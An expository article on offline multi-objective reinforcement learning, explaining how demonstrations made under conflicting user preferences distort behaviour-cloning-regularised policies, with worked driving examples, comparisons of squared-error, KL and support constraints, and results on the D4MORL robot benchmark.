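# Learning a policy for one user's preference from demonstrations made under many

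## Preferences as weights, and learning from recorded behaviour

A company that wants to train a self-driving car from recorded driving will usually have logs from many drivers with different preferences. Some were in a hurry and accelerated hard out of every junction, while others coasted to save fuel. If a customer wants a car that saves fuel, discarding the hurried drivers' logs would waste a lot of information the car needs about gradients and braking distances. But imitating those logs along with the rest can produce a car that also accelerates hard.

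The problem belongs to offline multi-objective reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses numerical rewards to train a policy, a rule that picks an action in each situation. "Multi-objective" means the reward consists of several separate scores, and "offline" means training uses a fixed dataset, with no new trials. The field's standard example of conflicting objectives is speed and energy efficiency. Zhu, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Scaling Pareto-Efficient Decision Making via Offline Multi-Objective RL*, open with a car that trades one off against the other according to its user's preference, and *Hindsight Preference Replay Improves Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same example for driving and for walking robots.

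### Objectives, returns and weights

The formal model is the multi-objective Markov decision process. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) defines it as a set of states (where the car is, how fast it moves), a set of actions (throttle, brake, steering), the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. It differs from an ordinary Markov decision process only in its reward function, which gives a list of numbers, one per objective, instead of a single number.

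The vector return of a drive is the sum of its rewards, taken separately for each objective. The average vector return of a policy is G = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ]. Suppose a hurried drive returns (9, 2), nine points for time and two for fuel, and a thrifty drive returns (3, 8). The hurried drive scores higher on time and the thrifty drive on fuel, so ranking them requires specifying how much each objective counts.

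A preference is a vector ω of non-negative weights that sum to one, and the utility of a return G is the weighted sum ω·G = ω₁G₁ + ω₂G₂ + … A customer with ω = (0.2, 0.8) gets a utility of 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.4 from the hurried drive and 7.0 from the thrifty one. With ω = (0.8, 0.2), the hurried drive gives 7.6 and the thrifty one 4.0.

The weights mean little until the units are fixed. Zhu and colleagues rescale each objective by the lowest and highest values in their dataset, so that speed and energy both run from 0 to 1. A weight of 0.8 on fuel would then depend on the range of fuel use in the data, and a few extreme drives would change what it means in litres. Rescaling is routine for simulated robots but much harder for people's values, which have no agreed scale to start from.

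A weighted sum also cannot express everything a user may want. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter whose employer fines every late arrival. Arriving early on Monday does not cancel the fine for arriving late on Tuesday, so no fixed set of weights on average journey time captures the commuter's preference. Linear weights are still the common choice in the field, as *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, largely because they reduce the problem to an ordinary single-objective one once ω is known.

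Some policies can be compared without weights. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. The Pareto front is the set of vector returns that no available policy dominates. Suppose three policies are available, with returns (4, 1), (1, 4) and (2, 2). None dominates another, so all three returns are on the front. If the objectives have weights w and 1 − w, the first policy earns 1 + 3w, the second 4 − 3w and the third 2. The larger of the first two is always at least 2.5, so the third policy is not optimal under any linear preference.

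Randomising between policies removes the oddity. Tossing a coin before each drive to choose between the first two policies gives an average return of (2.5, 2.5), which dominates (2, 2), so (2, 2) is no longer on the front. *A Reward-Free Viewpoint on Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* cites a 2023 result based on this intuition, which says that the achievable returns form a convex set, so training with linear weights can reach any point on the front. However, Hayes and colleagues point out that patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.

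### Learning from a fixed record

Actor-critic methods train two networks. The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total utility expected after taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. The actor is the policy, and training shifts it towards actions with high Q. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the immediate utility ω·r plus γ times its estimate for the next state and the action the actor would take there.

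That last ingredient causes trouble offline because the actor's next action may be one that nobody in the dataset ever took. Suppose no log contains a car entering a wet bend at 120 km/h. The critic still outputs a value for that action, extrapolated from fast driving on straight roads, and the value may be far too high. Training moves the actor towards actions with high estimated values, including those the critic has overestimated. The inflated value then enters the target for the state before the bend, so the error can spread through learning, as *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) explains. If the car could practise, it would slide and receive a bad reward, and the next update would lower the estimate, but a fixed dataset can't provide that correction. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) analysed this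 extrapolation error and proposed that a policy should visit roughly the states and actions in the data.

A recent survey, *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sorts the remedies under two ideas: keep the policy near the recorded behaviour, or make the critic pessimistic about unfamiliar actions. The plainest way to do the former comes from Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, who penalise the actor for departing from the recorded action. In the notation of Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy-regularized Offline Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, and for an actor that gives one definite action π(s) in each state, training minimises

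L_actor = −E[ Q(s, π(s)) − κ · L_bc(s, a) ], with L_bc(s, a) = ‖π(s) − a‖²,

where the average runs over the recorded pairs of state s and action a. In words: pick actions that the critic rates highly, and pay κ for every unit of squared distance from what the demonstrator did. L_bc is the cloning term (behaviour cloning is plain imitation) and κ is the regularisation weight. Fujimoto and Gu put their weight, λ, on Q instead, which comes to the same thing with κ = 1/λ. The change takes one line of code. Together with a rescaling of the inputs, it matched the best offline methods of its day on standard simulated robots, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it to teach the subject's basic trade-off.

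κ is hard to set. According to *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), too tight a constraint makes the policy copy the demonstrators' faults, while too loose a one allows unsupported actions again. *Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the cloning term limits performance because it keeps pulling the actor towards poor recorded actions even after the critic has identified better ones. With several objectives, there may be no single right κ because, as Lin and colleagues observe, the data cover good behaviour for some preferences better than for others.

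### Demonstrations made for somebody else

The recorded actions behind that ceiling are poor for every user when there is only one objective. When there are several, even a demonstrator who acts perfectly for their own preference can limit the learned policy in the same way, because those actions may be poor for a user with a different preference.

The target preference is the one the learned policy should serve, here the thrifty customer's. A behaviour policy is any policy that produced some of the recorded data, and a demonstration's behaviour preference is the one its maker acted under. A preference-inconsistent demonstration is one whose behaviour preference conflicts with the target preference. Lin and colleagues, who introduced the term, stress that such a demonstration can be arbitrarily bad under the target preference, even if it served its maker well.

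This defect is different from incompetence, which a third driver illustrates. That driver wanted to save fuel but braked late, lost momentum and finished with (2, 6).

| Drive | Vector return (time, fuel) | Utility at ω = (0.2, 0.8) | Utility at ω = (0.8, 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried, skilled | (9, 2) | 3.4 | 7.6 |
| Thrifty, skilled | (3, 8) | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Thrifty, clumsy | (2, 6) | 5.2 | 2.8 |

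The skilled thrifty drive dominates the clumsy one, but no drive dominates the hurried one, so an engineer who removed dominated drives from the dataset would discard the clumsy log and keep the hurried one. That is the wrong choice for the thrifty customer, to whom the clumsy drive is worth 5.2 and the hurried one 3.4. Zhu and colleagues separate the two defects in D4MORL, a dataset of simulated robots. Its "expert" recordings follow the best available policy for each preference, and its "amateur" recordings randomly perturb those actions.

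Different weights do not always conflict. Between the two skilled drives in the table, a driver with weights (0.6, 0.4) and one with (0.9, 0.1) both choose the hurried one, so either could learn from the other. With a finer choice of speeds they would choose different ones, so two preferences can be more or less inconsistent. Lin and colleagues measure this inconsistency by the cosine distance between the two weight vectors, which grows with the angle between them.

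A hurried driver's log is also still useful for training the critic. It records how much fuel a given manoeuvre burned and how many minutes it saved. Those facts hold whatever the driver's preference, so the critic can reweight them with the thrifty customer's ω. Lin and colleagues attribute the damage to the cloning term, which measures only the distance to the recorded action and doesn't include ω.

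### One policy per preference, or one network for all

The simplest design trains a separate policy for each preference. Each policy's ω is fixed from the start, and every demonstration left in the dataset affects that policy, which makes the effect of conflicting data easy to see. But covering many preferences this way takes many policies. Lin and colleagues test their two-objective methods at 101 evenly spaced preferences, and the same spacing with three objectives gives 5,151. Zhu and colleagues used existing collections of separate policies, with roughly 70 for one two-objective robot and 2,445 for a three-objective one.

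A preference-conditioned policy is a single network, π(a | s, ω), that takes the state s and the preference ω as inputs. In the actor-critic version, the critic also takes ω and outputs one value per objective, and the actor is trained to increase the sum of these values weighted by ω. Such a network can respond to weightings that were not used in training. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a recent example that also accepts a preference in words, such as "run economically".

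Conditioning the policy on preference weights changes where inconsistent demonstrations can do harm. If training pairs a hurried user's log with hurried weights, the network learns what to do for hurried users, and thrifty users need not be served worse. If the log has no label and training pairs it with thrifty weights, the conflict returns. Even correct labels don't guarantee that the network will use the weights. When Zhu and colleagues gave a transformer the preference as a separate item in its input sequence, the trained model tended to ignore it, and they had to attach the weights to every state, action and return in the sequence.

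### Scoring a set of policies

A method that serves many preferences produces many vector returns, so comparing two methods means comparing two sets of points. The usual measure is hypervolume. With two objectives, each policy's return and a shared reference point form opposite corners of a rectangle, and the hypervolume is the total area the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. Measured from the origin, policies with returns (4, 1) and (1, 4) cover 4 + 4 − 1 = 7 units, while two policies that both return (2, 2) cover 4. A network that gives every user the same compromise therefore tends to lose hypervolume, so the measure can detect the damage that mixed demonstrations do. Sparsity, which is usually reported with hypervolume, is the average squared gap between neighbouring returns along the front. Lower is better, but a set of identical policies scores a perfect zero, so sparsity is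 useful only alongside hypervolume.

Hypervolume has three weaknesses that matter here. First, it is sensitive to the reference point, as *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns. If that point moves from the origin to (1, 1), the first pair covers nothing, while the (2, 2) pair covers 1. Second, as Hayes and colleagues object, it rewards policies that nobody with linear preferences would choose. Adding (2, 2) to the first pair raises the total from 7 to 8 but helps no such user. Third, and worst, it ignores which user gets which policy. A network that gave the thrifty policy to hurried users and the hurried policy to thrifty ones would still score 7.

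Expected utility catches the swap. It is the average of ω·G over the preferences of future users, where G is the return of the policy that the network supplies for that ω. If all weightings are equally likely, the first pair scores 3.25 when each user gets the right policy and 1.75 when the assignment is reversed, which is below the 2 that everyone gets from (2, 2). (The version in Hayes and colleagues lets each user pick the best policy from the set, so it would miss the swap.)

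The choice of measure can substantially change the size of a result. On imperfect recordings of a simulated hopping robot, one version of the method of Lin and colleagues beat a network by Zhu and colleagues by 12 per cent on hypervolume, but achieved nearly three times the network's expected utility. Lin and colleagues attribute this difference to the network's poor policies for preferences outside its training range. Hypervolume ignores these dominated policies, whereas each one lowers expected utility.

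Zhu and colleagues had left out expected utility because they had no feedback from users. Lin and colleagues assumed that every preference is equally common. That assumption does little harm in a simulator, but with real customers it is a claim about what they prefer. If most of them want the thrifty car, an average over all weightings is a poor measure of how well the network serves them.

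## How conflicting demonstrations pull a policy off its target

The damage appears even in a single decision, where we can calculate its size. Suppose a car is about to pull out of a junction, and its action a ranges from −1 (accelerate hard) to +1 (accelerate gently). Let the fuel score be −(a − 1)² and the time score be −(a + 1)². A user who puts weight w on fuel and 1 − w on time then has utility −(a − (2w − 1))², minus a term that doesn't depend on a. That user's best action is a_ω = 2w − 1, which is +1 if they care only about fuel and −1 if they care only about time.

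### What the squared-error penalty does

Write the value a little more generally as Q(a) = −h(a − a_ω)², where h measures how steeply utility falls away from the best action. At the junction h is 1 for every user. The cloning term charges κ(a − aᵢ)² for each recorded action aᵢ. Its average over the data is κ(a − ā)² plus κ times the variance of the recorded actions, where ā is their mean. The variance doesn't depend on a, so it drops out, and the actor minimises

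h(a − a_ω)² + κ(a − ā)².

Setting the derivative to zero gives

a* = (h·a_ω + κ·ā) / (h + κ).

So the learned action is a weighted average of what the user wants and the mean of what everybody did.

Suppose half the demonstrators act at +1 and half at −1, so the mean recorded action is 0. The target is the thrifty user, who prefers +1. With κ = 1, the learned action is 0.5, which lowers the user's utility by 0.25. With κ = 4, the learned action is 0.2, which lowers it by 0.64.

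The learned policy does better than the average demonstrator but worse than the matching demonstrator, the one whose preference is closest to the target. The matching demonstrator acts at +1 and loses nothing, while the hurried half of the demonstrators lose 4 each, so the average loss is 2. Copying only the drivers who share the user's preference would therefore work better than the learned policy, but an evaluation against the dataset average would miss this.

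Under the formula, policies for opposite users also become more alike as κ grows. An actor trained on the same data for a target of −1 learns −0.5 at κ = 1 and −0.2 at κ = 4. The two users want actions that are 2 apart, but the learned actions are 1 apart at κ = 1 and 0.4 apart at κ = 4. Lin and colleagues saw this in simulated robots, where policies trained for opposite preferences on a whole mixed dataset earned very similar returns.

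### When the average suits nobody

Moderate acceleration is at least sensible at a junction, but a compromise between ways of passing an obstacle can cause a collision. Suppose some drivers passed an obstacle on the left (−1) and others on the right (+1), and any action between −0.6 and 0.6 hits it. The formula still gives 0.5 or 0.2, and both are collisions. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (Lee, Lee and Yoon, 2026) notes that a path on one side of an obstacle cannot be deformed into a path on the other without crossing it. *RoCUS* (2020), a work on understanding robot controllers, gives the same example for pure imitation, where squared error averages left and right into a head-on crash.

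An accurate critic would prevent this. It would account for the penalty of 10 for a crash, so the actor would stop at 0.6, the edge of the safe region. But nobody in the data crashed, so the critic has only two good routes to interpolate between and may well rate the middle highly too. Here the cloning term produces an action that nobody took, although it is meant to keep the policy away from such actions.

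*Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hunt and Zhou, 2022) tests policies on a dataset built to contain this conflict. The dataset has 10,000 actions in a plane, in four tight clusters above, below, left and right of an empty centre, and one cluster has the highest reward. Fujimoto and Gu's method could not settle on that cluster. A single bell curve fitted to all four puts most of its mass in the middle, where there are no data. A diffusion policy, which generates an action by removing noise in steps and can represent separate clusters, found the best one. *Behavior-Regularized Diffusion Policy Optimization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the fault as reducing the demonstrators to their "center of mass".

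### A penalty on probabilities

The usual alternative compares probabilities instead of actions. Let β(a) be the share of recorded actions that equal a, and let the policy π(a) be random. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/β(a)), is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as π favours actions that are rare in the data. It is infinite if π gives any probability to an action that β lacks. The actor now maximises

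Σ π(a)Q(a) − κ·KL(π‖β).

At the optimum, Q(a) − κ log(π(a)/β(a)) must take the same value for every action in use, since otherwise moving probability from one action to another would help. Solving for π gives

π*(a) = β(a)·exp(Q(a)/κ) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. This is the mixed behaviour distribution, reweighted towards actions that the user values. It keeps both clusters and puts nothing between them, so the car never drives into the obstacle. (Language-model training often uses the same penalty.)

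At the junction, the thrifty user assigns value 0 to a gentle start (+1) and −4 to a full hurried start (−1). The odds of a gentle start are therefore the odds in the data times exp(4/κ). With equal numbers of each kind of demonstrator, a gentle start has probability 0.98 at κ = 1 and 0.73 at κ = 4. At κ = 4, more than a quarter of the thrifty user's starts are full hurried ones, and the average value is −1.08.

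That does not make the KL penalty worse than squared error, which gave a loss of 0.64 at κ = 4, because the two κ scales are not comparable. Under squared error, κ multiplies a squared difference between actions, so measuring the pedal in millimetres instead of centimetres changes the effect of a given κ. Under KL, κ multiplies a difference in log-probability, which doesn't depend on the pedal's units. The two penalties do behave differently at very large κ. Squared error leads to the mean action, with a loss of 1, while KL leads to a random pick among the demonstrators, with a loss of 2. Averaging is therefore the safer error at the junction, although it is fatal at the obstacle.

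The mix of demonstrators matters under both penalties. The last column below repeats the calculation with only one thrifty demonstrator in five.

| Policy | Half the demonstrators thrifty | One in five thrifty |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error, κ = 1 | action 0.5, loses 0.25 | action 0.2, loses 0.64 |
| Squared error, κ = 4 | action 0.2, loses 0.64 | action −0.28, loses 1.64 |
| KL, κ = 1 | gentle with probability 0.98, loses 0.07 | gentle with probability 0.93, loses 0.27 |
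| KL, κ = 4 | gentle with probability 0.73, loses 1.08 | gentle with probability 0.40, loses 2.38 |
| Average demonstrator | loses 2 | loses 3.2 |

With strong regularisation, the policy for a user in the minority favours the majority's preference, so the car accelerates harder than the midpoint, or does so more often than not. The result depends on how many people of each kind happened to be in the log, even though the user's own preference stays the same.

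The KL solution also works only if the policy can represent it. Gao and colleagues point out that the regularised optimum generally has several peaks, so a policy restricted to one bell curve averages the conflicting demonstrations again. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Policy Improvement Operators* (2022) solves the problem first for a single bell curve and then for mixtures of them, because real datasets usually come from several different policies.

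### How bad a good demonstration can be

In these examples a hurried start leaves the thrifty user 4 worse off, but only because of the scale chosen. A conflicting demonstration can be arbitrarily bad for the target, because being optimal under ω′ limits how low ω′·G can be but not how low ω·G can be. For example, a driver who cares only about time would accept any fuel bill to save a second.

Less extreme weights limit how much of one objective a demonstrator will give up for each point gained on another. Someone with weights of 0.9 on time and 0.1 on fuel will give up at most nine points of fuel for each point of time gained, and someone with equal weights will give up at most one. The possible harm therefore grows quickly as the demonstrator's weights approach an extreme. It has an absolute ceiling only where the objectives have a limited range, as they do when rescaled to run from 0 to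 1.

### Why a smaller κ is not a cure

If the critic is right, every loss in the table's first four rows disappears as κ falls to zero. Suppose instead that the critic wrongly adds 2a to its estimate at the junction, so that Q̂(a) = −(a − 1)² + 2a. With no cloning term, the actor picks a = 2, which is beyond any action in the data, and the thrifty user loses 1. If all the demonstrators are thrifty, the action approaches the correct value of 1 as κ grows. It is 1.5 at κ = 1 and 1.2 at κ = 4.

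With the mixed data, the action is 2/(1 + κ). This happens to equal the target at κ = 1, but at κ = 4 the action is 0.4, giving a loss of 0.36. If the critic's slope had the opposite sign, the action would be 0 for every κ, giving a loss of 1. A strong cloning term is therefore safe when demonstrators share the user's preference, but when their preferences conflict, choosing κ means trading off two errors. Lin and colleagues report that lowering κ under squared error did not improve their policies and made some value estimates diverge.

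Longer tasks make both errors worse. If each critic update adds a bias of ε and passes it back to the previous state, the total bias is ε(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε at γ = 0.99. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) shows that biases accumulate this way even on datasets that cover all actions evenly, so unseen actions are not the only source.

When the learned policy acts, a small deviation leads to a state that the demonstrators rarely visited, where the next deviation is likely to be larger. If each step multiplies an existing deviation by 1.1, after 50 steps it is about 117 times its original size. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that this exponential growth can occur even in seemingly benign systems when both the expert and the learned policy are simple. With discrete actions, the growth is at most polynomial. The paper also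 proves that plain imitation avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out. Mixed demonstrations are spread out, but the theorem covers an expert with one aim, so it does not guarantee the same for a policy that averages several aims.

### The same records as evidence about consequences

Everything so far concerns copying the recorded action. The same record is still valid evidence for the critic, whichever user the policy is for, because in the formal model the next state and the vector reward don't depend on ω or on who gave the demonstration.

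At the junction, a hard start is worth 0 on time and −4 on fuel. From that record the critic can compute the start's value to the hurried user (0), to the thrifty user (−4) and to someone with equal weights (−2), and all three are correct. A demonstration can therefore be a good measurement even when it would be bad to imitate. Guo and Moothedath (2026) rely on the same separation between data and preference in *Provable Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning*. They study tasks that share their transition probabilities but differ in their rewards, and they first learn how to collect data without using any reward.

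The total return of a hurried drive is biased evidence about a hard start, because it also includes the effects of all the hurried choices that followed. The critic avoids this bias by learning one step at a time, using only the immediate reward and next state from the log.

It also requires that the log contain whatever influenced both the choice and the outcome. If drivers accelerated hard only on dry roads and the log omits the weather, a hard start will look safer than it is. Someone must also have scored the user's objectives. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds that entering a reward of zero where scores are missing often works well. *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead predicts the missing rewards and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. Both papers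 deal with a single reward per task.

This condition is probably the most important one for people whose values differ. A simulator reports speed and energy separately at every step, but a log of human choices often contains only the choice, which leaves nothing to reweight for another person.

### One penalty for every state

The same κ also applies both in states where the demonstrators agree and in states where they don't. At a red light, hurried and thrifty drivers both stop, so copying them is harmless and guards against a faulty critic. When they pull away from the junction, they drive differently. In an example with one state of each kind, everybody acts at the target of +1 in the first state, but the critic has the optimistic slope from above, so the user loses 1/(1 + κ)². In the second state, the demonstrators split evenly and the critic is accurate, so the user loses κ²/(1 + κ)².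 With a single κ, the smallest possible total loss is 0.5, at κ = 1, whereas a separate κ for each state could bring the total as close to zero as one likes.

Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Offline RL With Realistic Datasets*, prove a general version for data with a single objective. They call a dataset heteroskedastic if the variety of behaviour differs sharply between states, and they measure this by what they call differential concentrability:

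C = E[ ( √(D(s₁)/μ(s₁)) − √(D(s₂)/μ(s₂)) )² ].

Here D(s) is the divergence between the learned policy and the recorded behaviour in state s, μ(s) is how often s appears in the data, and the average is over pairs of states that the learned policy visits. C is zero if the policy diverges from the recorded behaviour equally in every state and all states appear equally often in the data. When C is large, guaranteeing safety requires a strong penalty, which caps the improvement over the recorded behaviour even with the best possible penalty weight.

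Their illustration is a maze with narrow corridors, where nearly all the recorded actions point the right way, and wide rooms, where they point in all directions. Two standard methods got stuck in the rooms even after tuning, and with weaker penalties they hit the corridor walls. Conflicting preferences would produce the same pattern whenever people with different aims share some constraints, which seems to me normal on a road.

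Singh and colleagues' remedy replaces a distribution constraint, which keeps the policy close to the recorded action frequencies, with a support constraint, which only forbids actions absent from the data. Their algorithm approximates this by reweighting the recorded actions in each state. In the standard maze datasets, the divergence varies little across states, with a standard deviation of about 2, compared with 9 and 18 in the two kinds of dataset they built. Good scores on the standard datasets are therefore weak evidence of how well a method handles mixed demonstrators.

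The distinction matters for preferences because a support constraint depends on whether any demonstrator took an action, not how many did. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) combines the options in one formula. Its optimal policy is proportional to exp(Q(a)/α)·β(a)^(λ/α), where α controls randomness and λ sets the type of constraint. Setting λ = α gives the KL solution, larger values approach pure imitation, and λ = 0 gives a support constraint. At the junction with one thrifty demonstrator in five and α = 4, the thrifty user gets a gentle start with probability 0.15 at λ = 8, 0.40 at λ = 4 and 0.73 at λ = 0. The 0.73 would be the same if only one driver in a hundred were thrifty, and lowering α brings it close to 1. The method tunes λ automatically but uses one value for the whole dataset, so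 the difficulty with uneven states remains.

Later work mostly supports the case for support constraints. *ReFORM* (2026) proves that a KL constraint is more restrictive than a support constraint, and adds that limiting the Wasserstein distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, cannot enforce a support constraint. For a deterministic actor, the squared-error cloning term is exactly a squared Wasserstein distance, which is consistent with the collision at the obstacle. *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience* (2026) proves that an idealised support constraint recovers the best policy that the data support. *DexDICE* (2026) varied the quality of its reference data in a small grid world that can be solved exactly. The support constraint kept returns high and costs low throughout, but the distribution constraint performed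 worse when the reference data for safe behaviour were poor.

Ignoring how many demonstrators took an action also removes some protection against poor value estimates. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the support constraint as generally considered the least restrictive option, since nobody can reliably judge actions outside the data. But an action that one driver took once is also in the data, and the critic's estimate for it may be very poor. Datasets with more kinds of demonstrator contain more of these rare actions.

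### Sharing data between tasks

Related work treats each goal as a separate task and studies whether tasks should share data. *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the tasks have the same dynamics and differ only in their rewards, and gives different user preferences as one example. Its method shares a record by recomputing the reward for the new task and leaving the action unchanged.

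One experiment tested data sharing on a simulated two-legged robot that had to run forward, run backward or jump. Sharing all the data between tasks helped in five of nine cases. The worst failure came when 5,000 expert jumping steps were combined with more than 25 times as many running steps. The jumping return fell from 1,575 to 885, while the divergence between the good jumping policy and the data rose from 3.1 to 27.5. These changes can't all be attributed to conflicting goals, because the running data were also of lower quality. When all three datasets were mediocre, sharing more than doubled the jumping return, from 351 to 776, although the divergence rose there too.

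A lower bound on performance accounts for both outcomes. With J for the expected return, n(s) for the number of records in state s, and c and α for constants, it has the form

J(π) ≥ J(β) − c/(1 − γ)² · E[ √(D(π, β)/n(s)) ] + α/(1 − γ) · D(π, β).

Sharing data raises n(s), which shrinks the middle term, but it can also raise the divergence D inside that term and lower J(β), the return of the pooled demonstrators. In the junction example, adding an equal number of hurried drivers lowers J(β) for the thrifty user from 0 to −2. Yu and colleagues (2021) therefore share a step only if a cautious estimate of its value for the new task exceeds a chosen quantile of the estimates for that task's own data.

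Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimistic Value Iteration for Multi-Task Data Sharing in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, object that such a rule may discard 90 per cent of the shared data, much of it informative. They attribute the problem to the policy constraint, under which different behaviour policies pull the learned policy in different directions. Their method drops the constraint and shares all the data. It trains several critics, measures uncertainty by how much they disagree, and subtracts a multiple of that uncertainty from the estimated value. For a class of linear models, they prove that how far the learned policy falls short of the optimal one depends only on how well the shared data cover the optimal policy's behaviour, and that adding data from other tasks cannot weaken this guarantee.

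But the guarantee is about the worst case, and a particular user can still lose. Suppose a gentle start is worth 0 to the thrifty user and a hard start is worth −4, and the penalty for an action with n records is 10/√n. If the log contains four gentle starts and no hard ones, the penalised value of a gentle start is 0 − 5 = −5, but the penalty on hard starts is enormous, so the car starts gently. Adding 400 hurried records raises the penalised value of a hard start to −4 − 0.5 = −4.5, so the car now accelerates hard and the user loses 4. The critic's value estimates are still correct, but the penalty is now 4.5 smaller for hard starts than for gentle ones, which outweighs the difference of 4 in their value to the user.

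## Simulation experiments that isolate the damage

The losses in the junction example follow from invented utilities. To measure the damage in a trained policy, researchers must know what every demonstrator wanted and be able to test the policy under any other preference. Simulated robots allow both. The main experiments use D4MORL, the benchmark that Zhu and colleagues built.

### The D4MORL benchmark

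D4MORL has six tasks. In HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Walker2d, a robot trades speed against energy use. In Hopper, a one-legged robot trades running against jumping, and a three-objective version adds energy use. In Ant, a four-legged robot is scored separately on its speed along the x and y axes, so the two most extreme users want it to run in perpendicular directions.

For each task, Zhu and colleagues used an existing ensemble of policies with different trade-offs. To record a demonstration, they drew a preference at random, picked a matching policy and ran it for up to 500 steps. They recorded 50,000 demonstrations for each combination of task, demonstrator quality and spread of preferences, or 1.8 million in all. The widest spread covers the feasible preferences evenly, and the other two cluster around the middle. A Hopper user who cares only about running, for example, does not have a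 feasible preference, because the robot can't run without leaving the ground.

The expert recordings repeat the chosen policy's actions exactly. To make the amateur recordings, Zhu and colleagues gave each action a 65 per cent chance of being multiplied by a random factor between 0.35 and 1.65. In Swimmer, they also replaced the remaining 35 per cent of actions with random ones. Conflict between preferences is therefore almost the only problem in the expert datasets, whereas the amateur datasets also contain poorly executed actions.

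Even an expert recording may be slightly suboptimal for its labelled preference, because the benchmark picks the policy whose returns divide in the ratio closest to the preference weights, which is not always the policy with the highest utility. Suppose the ensemble contains policies with returns (2400, 1600) and (2000, 2400). For a user with weights (0.6, 0.4), the benchmark picks the first because its returns match that ratio exactly, but its utility is 2,080, while the second policy's is 2,160.

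### Training for two opposite users

Lin and colleagues used this benchmark to show the effect of preference-inconsistent demonstrations. They used Fujimoto and Gu's method, with its squared-error cloning term, to train one policy for the preference (1, 0) and another for (0, 1). They repeated the training on the 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent of recordings whose known behaviour preferences were closest to the target. They ran the experiment on two datasets, Ant with amateur demonstrators and Hopper with expert ones.

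With all the data, both policies did worse than the behaviour policies, and their returns were nearly the same. For Ant, the user who wanted speed along x and the user who wanted speed along y therefore got robots that behaved much the same. Performance improved gradually as the distant recordings were left out. The robot, the learner and the two targets stayed the same throughout, so this gradual improvement is good evidence that the composition of the data matters.

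Lin and colleagues tried to fix the problem with smaller values of κ, between 0.1 and 1, on the same two datasets in full, but this did not work.

Shrinking the share makes the recordings agree better with the target, but it also makes them agree better with one another and leaves fewer of them, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of agreement with the target. A random subset of equal size would have shown whether the number of recordings matters. It probably matters little, since a fifth of the full dataset's roughly 25 million steps is still a lot. Agreement among the demonstrators is harder to dismiss, because a uniform set of recordings is easier to imitate whatever the demonstrators wanted. Training for (1, 0) on the fifth of the data closest to (0, 1) would separate this effect from that of agreement with the target, but Lin and colleagues did not report such a test.

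The choice of targets also makes the damage look large. Few demonstrators had preferences near (1, 0) or (0, 1), and none in the Hopper data cared only about running. The damage would be smaller for a user with middling weights, whose preferences are closer to the average demonstrator's.

### Filtering for every preference at once

In a larger comparison covering users of all kinds, Lin and colleagues trained a single preference-conditioned network and tested it at their usual 101 preferences. Without the filter, training pairs each recording with target preferences drawn at random from the whole range. With the strictest filter, training pairs each recording only with its own preference, which Lin and colleagues estimate from its returns.

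So the filter controls which users each recording can influence, much as a label would, without discarding anything from the dataset as a whole. The missing control for dataset size therefore matters less here than in the experiment with two targets.

The table gives the hypervolume with squared-error cloning, in millions for Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, tens of millions for Hopper and tens of thousands for Swimmer.

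| Robot | Amateur, unfiltered | Amateur, filtered | Amateur behaviour policies | Expert, unfiltered | Expert, filtered | Expert behaviour policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3.78 | 5.49 | 5.61 | 4.16 | 5.75 | 6.32 |
| Swimmer | 0.75 | 3.02 | 2.11 | 2.63 | 3.16 | 3.25 |
| HalfCheetah | 3.54 | 5.75 | 5.68 | 2.85 | 5.76 | 5.79 |
| Hopper | 1.55 | 1.83 | 1.97 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 2.09 |
| Walker2d | 2.63 | 4.99 | 4.99 | 3.99 | 4.92 | 5.21 |

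The network falls short of the behaviour policies by 19 to 64 per cent without the filter and by at most 9 per cent with it. The expert columns matter most, because those demonstrators were competent and the shortfall without the filter still reached 51 per cent on HalfCheetah.

The unfiltered expert score for Swimmer has the same mean (2.63) and spread (0.13) as the unfiltered amateur score for Walker2d, so one of them may be a copying error. The general pattern doesn't depend on either score.

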